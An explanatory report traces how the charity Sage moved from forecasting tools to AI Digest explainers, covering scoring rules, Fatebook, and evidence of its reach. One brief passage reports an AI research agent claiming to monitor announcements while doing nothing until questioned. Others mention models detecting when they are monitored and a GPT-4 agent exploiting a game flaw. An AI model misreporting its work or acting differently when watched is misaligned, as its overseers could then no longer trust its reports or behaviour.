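# Sage's move from forecasting tools to AI Digest and the AI Village

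## The forecasting platform Sage was founded to build, and why it was dropped

Sage is a small US charity, legally named Sage Future Inc and unrelated to the accounting software company. It began by building forecasting tools and now mostly shows people what AI systems can already do. Eli Lifland, Aaron Ho and Misha Yagudin founded it in 2022 to create a forecasting platform. After a few months the team dropped the platform and made training games instead, which it released later that year as Quantified Intuitions. It then released Fatebook, a tool for recording predictions. In October 2023 Sage began publishing interactive explainers of AI capabilities under the name AI Digest, and in April 2025 it started the AI Village, in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals in public. Its director is Adam Binksmith, who used to post as Adam Binks.

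### Credences, scores and crowds

A forecaster states a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that a bill will pass by June. A single forecast is hard to call right or wrong, but anyone can check a forecaster's calibration over many forecasts by comparing the stated probabilities with how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events they give a 70 percent chance will happen.

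Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful, since someone who answers every question with the long-run average is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell one question from another. Forecasting sites therefore also keep a score. The Brier score, where lower is better, adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the outcome, so a stated probability p of "yes" scores 2(1 − p)² if the answer is yes and 2p² if it is no. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.08 when the event happens and 1.28 when it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.5. A forecaster whose real credence is q has an expected score of 2q(1 − p)² + 2(1 − q)p², which is lowest at p = q, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real credence.

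Lifland published his own results in mid-2022 in *Personal forecasting retrospective*. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, he had a Brier score of 0.23 against a median of 0.301 for other predictors (lower is better), though he admitted he had sometimes picked questions where the crowd looked badly wrong. On Metaculus, a similar site, nearly all his forecasts below 5 percent or above 95 percent were right. He did worse at forecasting quantities, with too many outcomes landing at the far ends of his ranges.

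In crowd forecasting, many people give probabilities on the same question and a site combines them. The average estimate tends to be more accurate than the average individual's. Researchers on the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, found that picking out the most skilled people, or "superforecasters", raised accuracy further. Crowd forecasting requires resolvable questions, which someone can later settle by a rule fixed in advance. A vague question like "Will AI be dangerous?" has to be replaced with a specific one, such as "Will an AI system score above 80 percent on this test by 31 December?"

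The idea appealed to people in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of their choices about AI depend on guesses about the future, such as whether researchers should prepare for fast or slow progress. Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the movement since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave Metaculus $3 million because it believed more accurate and calibrated forecasts on AI and other subjects would help people in those fields make better decisions. Policy researchers had similar hopes. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) covered Foretell, a pilot in which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology used a crowd to anticipate changes in technology and security, starting with scenarios about the AI industry and US–China tensions.

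### A platform and a paid team

Lifland came to Sage as one of the stronger public forecasters. He ranked first overall on INFER, formerly Foretell, and his team, Samotsvety, had won the site's first two seasons. In *Eli Lifland on Navigating the AI Alignment Landscape*, he later told Gooen that the team had about 15 forecasters and published estimates on nuclear risk and AI.

The money came from the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund launched in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year. The fund had also said publicly that it wanted forecasting to inform political decisions. Sage proposed to build a pilot forecasting platform and pay a team of forecasters to answer questions that mattered to high-impact research. Ho wrote software and Yagudin advised part-time.

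A third-party aggregator of grant data puts the award at $700,000. It is the only source for the figure, since Sage named its funder but no sum when it described its founding. The amount would be typical of the fund's forecasting grants. *ftx grants*, a July 2022 copy of the fund's list, shows $2 million for the Swift Centre, a new team of expert forecasters; $1 million for the play-money prediction market Manifold; and $300,000 for Good Judgment.

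### Why the pilot disappointed

Sage built a decent test version of the platform and intended to release the code. The forecasting went less well. Sage said this was because its staff found it hard to write resolvable questions about the disputes that matter in AI governance, and because talented forecasters had little time. It published no count of questions, forecasters or clients with this explanation, so outsiders cannot tell which problem mattered more.

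Lifland had described both problems before Sage existed, in *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*. He reasoned that a forecast can affect an important decision only if someone writes a question whose answer bears on that decision, the forecast is accurate and trustworthy enough, and the person deciding is willing to use it. He doubted that willingness was the main obstacle, because he had watched organisations ask for crowd forecasts and get little they could act on.

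His advice on writing forecasting questions helps explain why good ones are hard to write about AI governance. He thought a good question should target a crux, a disagreement that would change what people do if it were settled. It should also resolve soon, be quick for generalists to get up to speed on, and require judgement rather than just extending a trend line. These criteria are hard to meet together in AI governance, because the cruxes tend to resolve far in the future and require expertise, while the events that can be measured next year are often points on a trend.

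Suppose two researchers disagree about whether AI companies will keep voluntary safety promises once keeping them becomes expensive. The optimist wants a funder to help companies write better promises, while the sceptic wants the money to go to lobbying for laws. A question writer who needs something checkable settles on "Will at least three leading AI companies publish a policy, by the end of next year, on when they would halt training?" Anyone can check the answer on the companies' websites. But both researchers expect a yes, the optimist (at, say, 90 percent) because the companies take safety seriously and the sceptic (at 85 percent) because publishing a document is easy. If the answer is yes, an onlooker should multiply the odds in favour of the optimist's view by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, which is too small a change to help the funder decide where to send the money.

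The writer could ask a question closer to the dispute, such as "Will a company delay a release by 30 days or more and cite its policy as the reason?" Both researchers might say 5 percent, the sceptic expecting companies to break their word and the optimist expecting no model to reach the danger threshold so soon. Adding "if a model reaches the threshold" would separate their estimates, perhaps to 20 percent for the sceptic and 80 for the optimist, so a yes would shift the odds fourfold toward the optimist's view. But someone would then have to decide whether a model had reached the threshold, using evidence that the company mostly holds, and if no model did, the question would go unanswered.

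As a remedy, Lifland proposed taking someone who expected transformative AI around 2030 and someone who expected it after 2100, and working with them to find the earliest events on which their predictions differed. By 2024, he was remarking that no one had had much success with this. His example was Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent alignment researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance and found only a bet loosely related to that disagreement.

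In a forum thread, a commenter called Lizka suggested that the real bottleneck was whether institutions such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would use forecasts at all. Lifland, posting as elifland, replied that useful questions seemed easier to write for the CDC than for AI safety, and that he would expect a crowd to do a bit better than the agency's models and experts. But he doubted that the result would "move the needle" even there. He thought people with a settled view of the world rarely change it because of a forecast, unless the question addresses the crux of their disagreement and they have learned to trust the forecasters' reasoning.

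Even when a forecasting question resolves clearly, people may not know what to conclude from the result. Lifland and the crowd badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on MATH and MMLU, two standard tests of mathematical problem-solving and general knowledge. Because of this miss, he moved his median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. (AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025.) But he admitted in the retrospective that he had no clear method for using a surprising benchmark result to revise his view of when AI would transform the world, which is the kind of view a funder would want from him.

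Lifland knew from his own experience that the public sites wasted forecasters' time. Metaculus rewarded putting a little effort into many questions, and he spent several months predicting every question due to resolve within a year and a half before deciding that he should have studied a few important ones in depth. Explaining his forecasts also lowered his score, because other forecasters then moved closer to his number. The best-funded initiative he knew of, a Metaculus tournament on AI progress backed by Open Philanthropy, drew only 25 to 35 forecasters per question. When the organisers began requiring three comments from each participant, most of the comments were very brief.

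Paying a team fixes the incentives, because the funder can choose the questions and require written reasons. But it doesn't increase the number of good forecasters, which Lifland had already suspected might be small. He had also written that making a real contribution on an important question could take hours or days of research. If ten forecasters each took two days, they would work a total of twenty days to produce one probability.

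### Lifland's departure and the case against crowd forecasting

Lifland stepped down in 2022 and became a part-time adviser. Sage cited, among other things, that he had come to think AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, was extremely important and that crowd forecasting was not a promising way to work on it.

Lifland made the fuller argument in 2024, after Open Philanthropy made forecasting its own funding area, which Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program*. He thought most of the funder's past forecasting grants were much less valuable than its AI safety grants. He was criticizing only platforms and markets where many people spend a little time on each question and have no strong reason to explain their forecasts. He also thought effective altruists overrated superforecasters, who come from the small group of people willing to make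 a hundred forecasts on a public site. He guessed that very roughly 30 to 60 percent of full-time AI safety workers could become superforecasters if they put in the hours.

A deeper problem was that long-term questions about AI might require expertise that generalist forecasters lack. Generalists do well at geopolitics, but nobody would ask a superforecaster for the best move in a chess game. Lifland also expected grantmakers to beat superforecasters at predicting how a grant would turn out, even though that is also forecasting. He could not say where long-term AI questions fell between geopolitics and chess. If they are closer to chess, Sage's plan had a flaw that better question-writing would not have fixed.

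Lifland also found the public results of Metaculus and INFER underwhelming for their cost. In *Forecasting Newsletter for November and December 2022*, a fellow member of Samotsvety had already written that they could not see what INFER's parent organisation had done with $8 million from Open Philanthropy, when Manifold had started with $1 million. Lifland allowed that private influence on officials might explain some of the gap between cost and public results, but he doubted it.

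Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting tools, agreed with much of this and thought at least 95 percent of Manifold was useless, but he valued the ordinary use of forecasts more highly. He compared forecasting to accounting, which seldom leads to a dramatic decision but still guides an organisation better than guesswork. The two men recorded a conversation about it, and Gooen wrote in his summary that people in the movement had no agreed definition of "forecasting", which explained some of their disagreement over its importance. Lifland conceded that he had probably been too harsh on projects unrelated to AI. An earlier reply to Lifland on the forum is harder to dismiss. It argued that every available input to many key decisions is poor, so a weak forecast can still be worth considering alongside the others. This argument supports consulting existing forecasts more than it supports a charity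 paying a team to make new ones.

A later forum post, *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, argued that early grants could be justified as long shots, but that funders should have stopped after repeated failures. It said forecasting had survived because it had become part of the movement's culture. One defender replied that forecasting contests find talented people, such as Lifland. He had gone on to help write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might overtake human abilities within a few years. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, he was still discussing how to project the growth of computing power and of the tasks AI can complete. So he kept forecasting after he gave up on crowds as a tool for alignment. His career is some evidence that the contests find able people, but not that a platform like Sage's would have helped anyone make decisions.

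Sage continued some of its older work, expanding Samotsvety's capacity and taking occasional forecasting commissions. Open Philanthropy later paid it $7,275 for a list of questions about AI capabilities in 2025, with Lifland leading the work, according to Good Ventures' *Sage — AI 2025 Forecasting Questions*. It is easier to write resolvable questions about capabilities than about governance, because a test score can settle the answer.

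In 2022, though, Sage had moved its main effort to apps that would help effective altruists put numbers on their own beliefs. It announced the change while the Future Fund was still its funder, so FTX's collapse that November cannot have prompted the change. The new direction fit poorly with the founder's earlier reasoning. In *Bottlenecks*, Lifland had listed better reasoning among forecasters as a secondary benefit and doubted that small improvements to many minor decisions could match getting a few important ones right.

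## The calibration games and the Fatebook prediction tracker

When Sage released Quantified Intuitions in 2022, it said that many effective altruists still felt uncomfortable putting numbers on their beliefs and preferred words like "likely" and "plausible". Two colleagues can agree that a project is likely to succeed when one means 55 percent and the other means 90, and they may not notice the disagreement until the project is in trouble. Sage had only anecdotal evidence of how common the problem was, but wrote that it was "likely" to get worse as the movement took in newcomers who weren't used to stating credences. When a reader pointed out the use of "likely", Sage replied that it had kept the word because it made the point. Sage hoped the apps would improve the movement's epistemics, or how well people form and update beliefs.

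### Games for practising estimates

The calibration game asks trivia questions with numerical answers, such as what share of the world's population died in the 1918 flu pandemic. The player picks a confidence level, say 90 percent, and gives a lower and an upper bound that should contain the true answer with that probability. Over twenty questions at 90 percent, a well-calibrated player's ranges should contain about 18 of the true answers. If they contain only 12, the ranges are too narrow. Even a perfectly calibrated player will get 16 or fewer about 13 percent of the time, because twenty questions is a small sample.

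Many of the questions came from a set of flashcards of key numbers for effective altruists, and Sage later added a deck on how the world has changed in 200 years. One early player, Hauke Hillebrandt, spent a few hours on the game. He always chose 90 percent confidence and gave ranges spanning a factor of ten, such as 1 to 10 percent for the flu question. The answer almost always fell within his range, which suggests that his ranges were too wide for 90 percent confidence. He played for the rare misses, because they showed him which subjects he misjudged by orders of magnitude, and he suggested that the game repeat the worst misses soonest.

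Sage turned this suggestion into an add-on for Anki, a flashcard program that repeats cards on a schedule. The add-on, which Sage described as experimental, asks for a range on any card with a numerical answer. Sage explained on the forum LessWrong that the add-on picks the confidence level at random from 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95 percent, so that users eventually see their calibration at each level. One reader promised to add it to all their decks. Someone asked two months later how it had worked out, but nobody replied.

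In *Introducing Pastcasting*, Sage pointed out that calibration training with trivia doesn't teach people to find a base rate, extend a trend or judge whether a news source is trustworthy. Forecasting real events teaches these skills, but the answers can take months or years to arrive. Pastcasting avoids the wait by using questions that Metaculus and Good Judgment Open have already resolved. The player sees a question as it stood on a past date and skips it if they know what happened. They can research it with a search engine that returns only pages from before that date. Because websites change their old pages, the engine also looks for archived copies, though this is slow and some players don't wait for it. The player then gives a probability and gets a score immediately.

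The score is the logarithm of the probability the player gave to the actual outcome, minus the logarithm of the crowd's probability at the time. A player who copies the crowd gets zero. If the crowd said 60 percent and the player says 80, the player gains 0.29 points (in natural logarithms) when the event happens and loses 0.69 when it doesn't. A player who believes 80 percent can expect to gain about 0.09 points by saying so, but to lose about 0.05 by exaggerating to 95 percent.

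Later information is hard to keep out of a game about forecasting past events. One player found that 2 of 30 questions gave away the answer in their descriptions. Another kept remembering events from after a question's deadline, which distorted their guesses. That player also couldn't tell whether pastcasting helped more than forecasting on ordinary sites. Sage relied on players not to cheat and saw the game mainly as training.

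In February 2023 Sage added the Estimation Game, a monthly set of ten Fermi questions, which ask for a rough figure that the player can build up from simpler guesses. To estimate the number of piano tuners in New York, a player might guess that the city has three million households, that one in fifty has a piano and that each piano needs tuning once a year. That makes 60,000 tunings a year, so if a tuner can do 1,000, the city needs about 60 tuners. People played alone or in teams, and a game took 10 to 40 minutes. The site ranked scores on a global leaderboard, and local groups could run the game as a ready-made event. Later rounds covered AI, nuclear risk and animal welfare. A contractor wrote most of the questions in about four and a half hours a month.

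### Fatebook

People use Fatebook to forecast questions from their own lives and work. Binksmith announced a Slack version in May 2023, the website in July and a Chrome extension in February 2024. A user types a question such as "Will I finish the report by Friday?" and gives a probability. Fatebook recognises common date phrases and fills in the deadline. Later it emails a reminder, and the user marks the question yes, no or ambiguous. Over time the user builds up a Brier score and a calibration chart. Questions stay private unless the user shares them.

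In Slack, someone types a command and a question, and everyone in the channel can add a probability. The browser extension can put a question inside a Google document, next to the plan or argument it concerns. Binksmith later added an early Firefox version, a way to import forecasts from a spreadsheet, and a separate track record for each question tag.

At launch, Fatebook took the plain average of a team's forecasts. In the comments on *Fatebook for Slack*, a user at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, asked for the geometric mean of the odds instead. The choice matters when someone is very confident. If one colleague says 50 percent and another says 99, the plain average is 74.5 percent. Their odds are 1 to 1 and 99 to 1, which have a geometric mean of about 10 to 1, or 91 percent. Sage agreed that the geometric mean was probably a better default, though the user thought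 less technical organisations might want something easier to follow.

### Reading a Fatebook score

The Brier score also has a simpler form, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains. It counts the squared error only once, so every score is half as large, and an 80 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if not. Sage didn't give a formula when it announced Fatebook, but according to the blog post *What is a good Brier score?*, Fatebook uses the doubled form. Someone who always says 50 percent would therefore score 0.5 on Fatebook and 0.25 in the simpler form. A score of 0.3 is clearly better than that person's score on Fatebook but worse than it in the simpler form, so people can easily misread their results if they mix up the two.

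Both forms penalize overconfidence. Suppose a user forecasts many events that each have an 80 percent chance of happening. In the simpler form, always saying 80 percent gives an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while always saying 95 percent gives 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.9025 = 0.1825. On Fatebook these scores become 0.32 and 0.365. Luck can hide a difference this small over a few dozen forecasts, so the calibration chart is often a better way to detect overconfidence.

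Beeminder, a company that makes software for sticking to goals, published a team member's Fatebook chart. Events he had called 90 percent likely happened only 55 percent of the time. Forecasts like these would average about 0.74 on Fatebook's scale, where lower is better, so he would have scored better on them by saying 50 percent every time. A single chart can't show whether he later corrected this overconfidence.

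Scores are less useful for comparing people. In *A complaint about using average Brier scores*, a user whose team had just installed Fatebook pointed out that the best possible expected score depends on the question. In the simpler form of the Brier score, it is 0.25 for a coin flip but 0.09 for an event with a 10 percent chance. A mediocre forecaster of near-certain events can therefore beat an excellent forecaster of uncertain ones. The user noticed that this discouraged them from forecasting highly uncertain things, which are often where a team most needs to hear what people think. Fatebook also gives a relative score, which compares people who answered the same question, but that can't help with a prediction only one person made. Some early Slack users also opposed a team leaderboard because they thought colleagues would try to optimize their scores, and Sage didn't make the leaderboard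 a priority.

### Hopes and evidence

Sage hoped that recording predictions would discourage wishful thinking, help people stop talking past each other and reveal talented forecasters in fields that public sites rarely cover. In *Concrete benefits of making predictions*, a Fatebook developer gave examples from their own work. Before submitting code, the developer estimated the chance that a reviewer would accept it the first time, and improved it if the estimate was below about 75 percent. Colleagues each estimated the chance that they would hire a candidate, so that they would discuss any difference between their estimates before the decision was due.

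These benefits sound plausible, but the developer was promoting the product, and much of the value seems to come from stopping to ask the question. Users can also influence many of the personal outcomes they predict. A runner who forecasts an 85 percent chance of finishing an ultramarathon may train harder as a result, so a good score would reflect effort as well as judgement.

Sage doesn't appear to have published user counts for any of the tools, and the public evidence is mostly testimonials and forum comments. The careers charity 80,000 Hours and Samotsvety both tested the Slack version. On Sage's *Fatebook for Slack* page, a director at 80,000 Hours praised the clear view it gave of predictions across the organisation. Beeminder's co-founder said his team had used it to estimate whether a trial feature would eventually reach all users, which helped them decide whether to build it. But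 the testers came from Sage's own circle (Lifland and Yagudin helped run Samotsvety), and the comments don't show how many teams kept using the tool after the first few months.

The most enthusiastic review came from Raemon, a LessWrong user, who commented on *Introducing Fatebook* that the tool had been a "game changer" for using predictions in decisions. He also donated $1,000 to Sage. He relied on the browser extension because he planned in Google Docs, but complained that predictions took up too much room in Slack, making it awkward to post three at once on different sides of a question. Another reviewer said that using Fatebook was becoming as automatic as searching Google. In *Do you use Fatebook?*, a thread on Beeminder's forum, someone who had been predicting their own tasks and other people's behaviour called the results so far "meh".

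Raemon also tried to teach the habit in *Fluent, Cruxy Predictions*. One reader embedded two Fatebook questions in a comment, giving a 65 percent chance of finishing the post within two weeks and a 75 percent chance of finding a suitable area of life to try the method on. Predictions like these take very little effort. It is harder to choose questions whose answers would change a plan, and Sage's paid forecasters had struggled with much the same problem.

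### Funding, and the turn towards AI

Open Philanthropy gave Sage $550,000 to develop and maintain Fatebook, Quantified Intuitions and similar tools. In explaining its interest in forecasting, the funder argued that probabilities reduce the confusion caused by vague language. It also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that training forecasters can improve accuracy, as can selecting them and combining their answers. This research supports the calibration game more than it supports Fatebook, because Tetlock's forecasters answered shared sets of questions, while Fatebook's users mostly write their own and often answer them alone.

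Sage later applied for more money on Manifund, a site where projects seek funding. By then Open Philanthropy had given Sage $1.1 million for all its work. Sage wanted to let Fatebook handle questions about dates and quantities, improve the version for organisations and perhaps build custom tools for influential teams such as grantmakers. Asked how the project might fail, Sage said its general user base might not grow and high-impact teams might not use Fatebook more. It also said it might find no evidence for the uncertain parts of its theory of change, its account of how its work should lead to the result it wants, and then fail to move to something better.

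Focusing on high-impact teams partly addresses Lifland's old doubt about improving many minor decisions, because a small improvement in a grantmaker's judgement could affect millions of dollars. But it also makes success harder to achieve, since thousands of people predicting whether they'll go to the gym would count for little if few grantmakers used the tool. Sage would also have to show that the grantmakers' decisions improved.

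The Manifund plan also included "AI for epistemics", which Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* defines as AI-powered tools and services that help people work out what's true. Binksmith wrote on the forum that Sage was considering work on this and was hiring technical staff. Depending on its experiments, Sage might add AI to Fatebook, build something new or drop the idea. In 2024 it hired an engineer, Jonny Spicer, for the forecasting tools and advertised for a second. Sage does not seem to have published any results, so it is unclear whether the experiments failed or other work took priority.

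AI forecasters improved quickly in the meantime. In summer 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged that the best AI systems and the best humans were too close to separate clearly. Humans took the first two places in one recent Metaculus tournament, and an AI system came third. The blog's author paid $8 to ask one system whether Americans would get half as many colds by 2040. Five minutes later it returned an estimate of 7 percent, with 212 sources. A human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10 percent.

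Developers can also correct an AI system's calibration without having it practice. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, reports that adjusting the systems' probabilities with a curve fitted to their past forecasts and outcomes improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Players of the calibration game try to learn roughly the same adjustment through practice.

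Inexpensive AI forecasts weaken the case for training people to predict elections or wars. They do less to replace Fatebook, where a question such as whether a team will hire a particular candidate depends on things only the team knows. People also have to decide when to trust AI forecasts. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres, and they gave 1 and 2.2 percent. The author, whose movement was working hard for such a treaty, remained hopeful, reasoning that the question was too unlike those on which AI forecasters had proved themselves. He admitted that this looked bad in an essay about other people's reluctance to trust them.

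Sage kept the tools running as its attention shifted. It made a page where people could predict their year in 2025, privately or with colleagues. Its donation page, *Sage Future*, lists Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions alongside AI Digest. Sage does not appear to have formally ended its forecasting work. But when Raemon sent his long list of suggested improvements, Sage replied that they were good ideas and that other projects now left little time for Fatebook.

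## AI Digest's explainers and the reasons Sage gave for making them

From October 2023, Sage spent a growing share of its time on AI Digest. By June 2025, it had published ten explainers and demonstrations on the site. That month, it set out its plans in *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, AI Digest's funding application on Manifund.

### What the explainers show

AI Digest's *How fast is AI improving?* (2023) opens with four OpenAI language models answering the same question. GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-3.5 (2022) get it wrong, and GPT-4 (2023) gets it right. The explainer lists the models' approximate costs, including about $4,600 for GPT-2 and $50 million for GPT-4. Readers can compare the models' answers on other subjects. Charts then show how language models scored on benchmarks, which are standard tests of hundreds or thousands of questions. Sage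 explains the improvement by saying that performance rises fairly predictably with spending, and that spending on training the most capable systems had tripled each year since 2009.

The explainer then describes a failed prediction. In 2021, forecasters in a prize tournament run by Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley expected the best score on the MATH test to reach 13 percent in 2022 and 21 percent in 2023. The actual scores were 50 and 70 percent. Lifland had made a similar mistake in his own forecasts.

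Further down, readers can follow GPT-4 through a hacking exercise. Sage had set the model up as an agent, meaning it could run commands on a computer as well as write text. It downloaded the code of a rock-paper-scissors game and exploited a flaw that let it win every time. Sage told readers that it had cherry-picked this success and that such agents were still unreliable. Later examples concern weak safeguards, and the explainer ends with proposals for regulation and technical safety research. This order of topics steers readers towards the conclusion that AI is becoming dangerous and needs regulating, although AI Digest promises on its about page to present the facts about what models can do and let readers draw their own conclusions.

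In a later demonstration, visitors could direct an AI agent themselves, so people who knew AI only from chatbots could see how a model carried out a task. Binksmith publicised it in November 2024, inviting people to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, any task they liked. In his example, Claude looked for security holes in a shopping website that Sage used as a testbed.

AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents* is mostly text and charts that appear as the reader scrolls. It presents work by METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do on their own. METR gave leading agents from 2019 to 2026 about 230 tasks, mostly in coding, and compared their success rates with the time each task takes a human professional. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. An agent that completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour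 tasks and few of the day-long ones has a time horizon of about two hours.

Time horizons have grown exponentially. A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. This means it grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year at METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, and by a factor of 8 at the four-month doubling time of 2024–2025.

Sage updated this explainer in March 2026. It now opens with the claim that ChatGPT could do 30-second coding tasks in 2022 and that agents can now do tasks that take people more than fourteen hours. The 50 percent success rate appears only later, so people who read just the opening could think that agents finish such tasks reliably. The long-run projection also doesn't match the opening, because it still has agents reaching eight-hour tasks in 2027. Going from fourteen hours in March 2026 to a working month of 167 hours takes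 about 3.6 doublings. Agents would get there in spring 2028 at the slower rate, a year earlier than Sage projects, or around May 2027 at the faster one. Sage does mention that the faster trend could bring month-long tasks in 2027, and it warns that an estimate based on one year of data is less robust.

### Four design principles

Sage listed four principles for this work in its AI Digest application. Viscerality meant showing rather than telling, preferably by letting people interact with a model's output themselves. Informativeness meant giving readers accurate ideas that were general enough to help them predict AI and its effects. Importance meant concentrating on the capabilities likely to matter most, such as speeding up AI research, acting independently and deceiving people. Immediacy meant giving readers as much as possible at the start and keeping things short.

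The four answers at the top of *How fast is AI improving?* are visceral because a reader who has never heard of a benchmark can see three models fail and the fourth succeed. But a vivid example can mislead readers about how often something happens, as the hacking run would have done if Sage hadn't said it had chosen that run.

The principle of importance helps account for a December 2024 explainer on AI self-awareness. Sage worked with the researcher Sanyu Rajakumar to run an existing benchmark on more models. Binksmith reported that more capable models were generally better at telling when someone was monitoring them, though a recent update to GPT-4o was an exception. A model that can tell when it is being monitored could behave well then and differently at other times. The explainer also covered an experiment on this behaviour that Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had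 released a day earlier.

### A gradual change of direction

Sage doesn't appear to have published a post announcing a move from forecasting to AI explainers, so the dates here come from grants, product releases and staff roles. AI Digest began three months after Fatebook's website opened and four months before its Chrome extension came out, so for a while Sage was building both. Good Ventures' *Sage — AI Explainers* dates Open Philanthropy's $550,000 grant for AI Digest to May 2024. Open Philanthropy classed the grant as work on the potential risks of advanced AI. Sage's forecasting tools received the same amount that year, so the shift is hard to explain by the main funder paying more for explainers.

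Binksmith stopped leading the epistemics projects around January 2025. By June, AI Digest had the equivalent of 2.75 full-time staff, including three-quarters of Binksmith's time. Zak Miller, a former philosophy professor, built explainers, and Shoshannah Tekofsky, a data scientist, wrote them and led outreach.

Sage kept the forecasting tools while its people and attention moved gradually towards AI Digest. Binksmith still helped maintain the tools, and an epistemics team continued that work. Binksmith's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum lists AI Digest, Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions as things he is building. Metacast's *165* (2025), the listing for an October podcast interview, describes Sage's work as both explainers and forecasting platforms.

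Forecasting also continued inside AI Digest. According to its about page, the first step in making an explainer is to forecast which capabilities will matter most in the coming months and years. Sage had set out in 2022 to run its own forecasting platform, but AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, last updated in June 2026, displays median predictions from Metaculus and Manifold. One gives an 80 percent chance that the New York Times will get a favourable result in its copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft by December.

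In early 2025, Sage told a team of AI agents to make good predictions on Manifold. They bet that OpenAI would not release its o3-mini model in January, then hastily sold eight hours later at a 40 percent loss. Binksmith noticed that the agent acting as lead researcher kept claiming to monitor OpenAI's announcements but did nothing until someone asked how it was monitoring them. It then started looking at OpenAI's blogs and documents.

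The largest forecasting project within AI Digest was a survey on how AI would progress in 2025. Sage ran it with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and 421 people took part between November 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts were good on most benchmarks. Respondents expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best system reached 40.7. They did worse on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, expecting 62 percent when the result was 82. They also underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion by the end of the year when it reached $30.4 billion.

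The survey again showed how hard it is to write resolvable questions. One question asked whether OpenAI would rate any of its models as a "high" risk for helping people create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. It depended on OpenAI continuing to rate its models in the same way, but the company replaced its rating system in April 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) concluded in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they could no longer resolve the question, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes in its table.

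The organisers still found the exercise useful enough to repeat, and in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland invited people to a second survey made with AI Digest. In the first survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had done about as well as people who expected it later, so one year's results gave little evidence about which group was right.

### Why Sage wanted to explain AI

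Sage wrote in its AI Digest application that its long-term aim was to become a trusted and widely followed source during an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems help build better AI systems and capabilities rise very quickly. Officials and the public would then have little time to work out what was happening or whom to believe, so Sage wanted to build an audience and a reputation beforehand. It hoped its explainers would do some good in the meantime.

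Sage cared most about the decisions of policymakers and of companies trying to build human-level AI, but it chose to write mainly for educated people interested in AI, along with policy professionals in government and think tanks. Sage said it didn't concentrate on policymakers because its team had little policy expertise and because some advisers had told it that a broader audience would give it more influence on policy in the long run. It said it would be most likely to change this approach if it hired someone with policy experience, ideally based in Washington.

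Sage expected its explainers to work mainly by influencing readers, who would in turn influence the news media, experts and wider public opinion, and through them governments, especially the US government. It also expected to reach some policymakers directly, because good explainers would spread among them too, and policy experts had recommended Twitter as a way to reach many of them. The explainers could also influence staff at AI companies, who might change their employers' behaviour without government involvement. Sage was less excited about this route but wasn't confident in that ranking.

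Sage gave these reasons for making explainers, but it doesn't seem to have argued publicly that they do more good than forecasting tools, so any account of why it preferred them is partly guesswork. Lifland stayed on as an adviser after he left, so his doubts about crowd forecasting may have played a part. But he left more than a year before AI Digest began, and Sage built Fatebook in between. Explainers also suited Sage's existing skills, because both they and the forecasting tools needed people who could design good interactive websites. Sage's description of its mission, "tools to make sense of the future", covered both.

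Explainers avoid one problem the forecasting platform had, which was finding resolvable questions that two sides of a dispute would answer differently. But a forecast for a particular funder is at least meant to affect a particular decision, whereas an explainer on the open web could influence thousands of decisions or none, and its makers would struggle to find out which.

### Evidence that the explainers worked

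For Sage's plan to work, people have to find the explainers, learn something true from them, and then say or do something that eventually affects a government or company. The published evidence is mostly about the first step, finding the explainers. In June 2025 Sage reported about 15,000 subscribers to its mailing list, 1.6 million impressions on Twitter over twelve months and about a million views on Reddit. Its Twitter following had grown from about 800 to 3,800 in two and a half months. Impressions measure how often posts appear on screens, so they overstate the number of readers. Sage said the impressions came largely after the launch of the AI Village and the METR explainer, so they are hard to credit to the explainers as a whole. *How fast is AI improving?* reached the front page of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, but later articles drew little attention there.

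The best evidence that Sage's work reached government comes from Britain, where the civil service used *How fast is AI improving?* and the agent demonstration in its training materials on frontier AI. Sage hadn't designed either for policymakers. It didn't say how many officials took the training, and it's unclear whether the training changed any of their decisions. Organisers of training camps for EU policymakers and of several AI safety courses also used Sage's material.

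Other signs are weaker. A senior White House adviser on AI followed Sage on Twitter, but following an account takes little effort. In 2026, AI Digest's front page, *Interactive AI explainers*, listed the US Department of Energy, Britain's technology ministry and OpenAI among its readers' workplaces, but this would be true even if only one reader worked at each.

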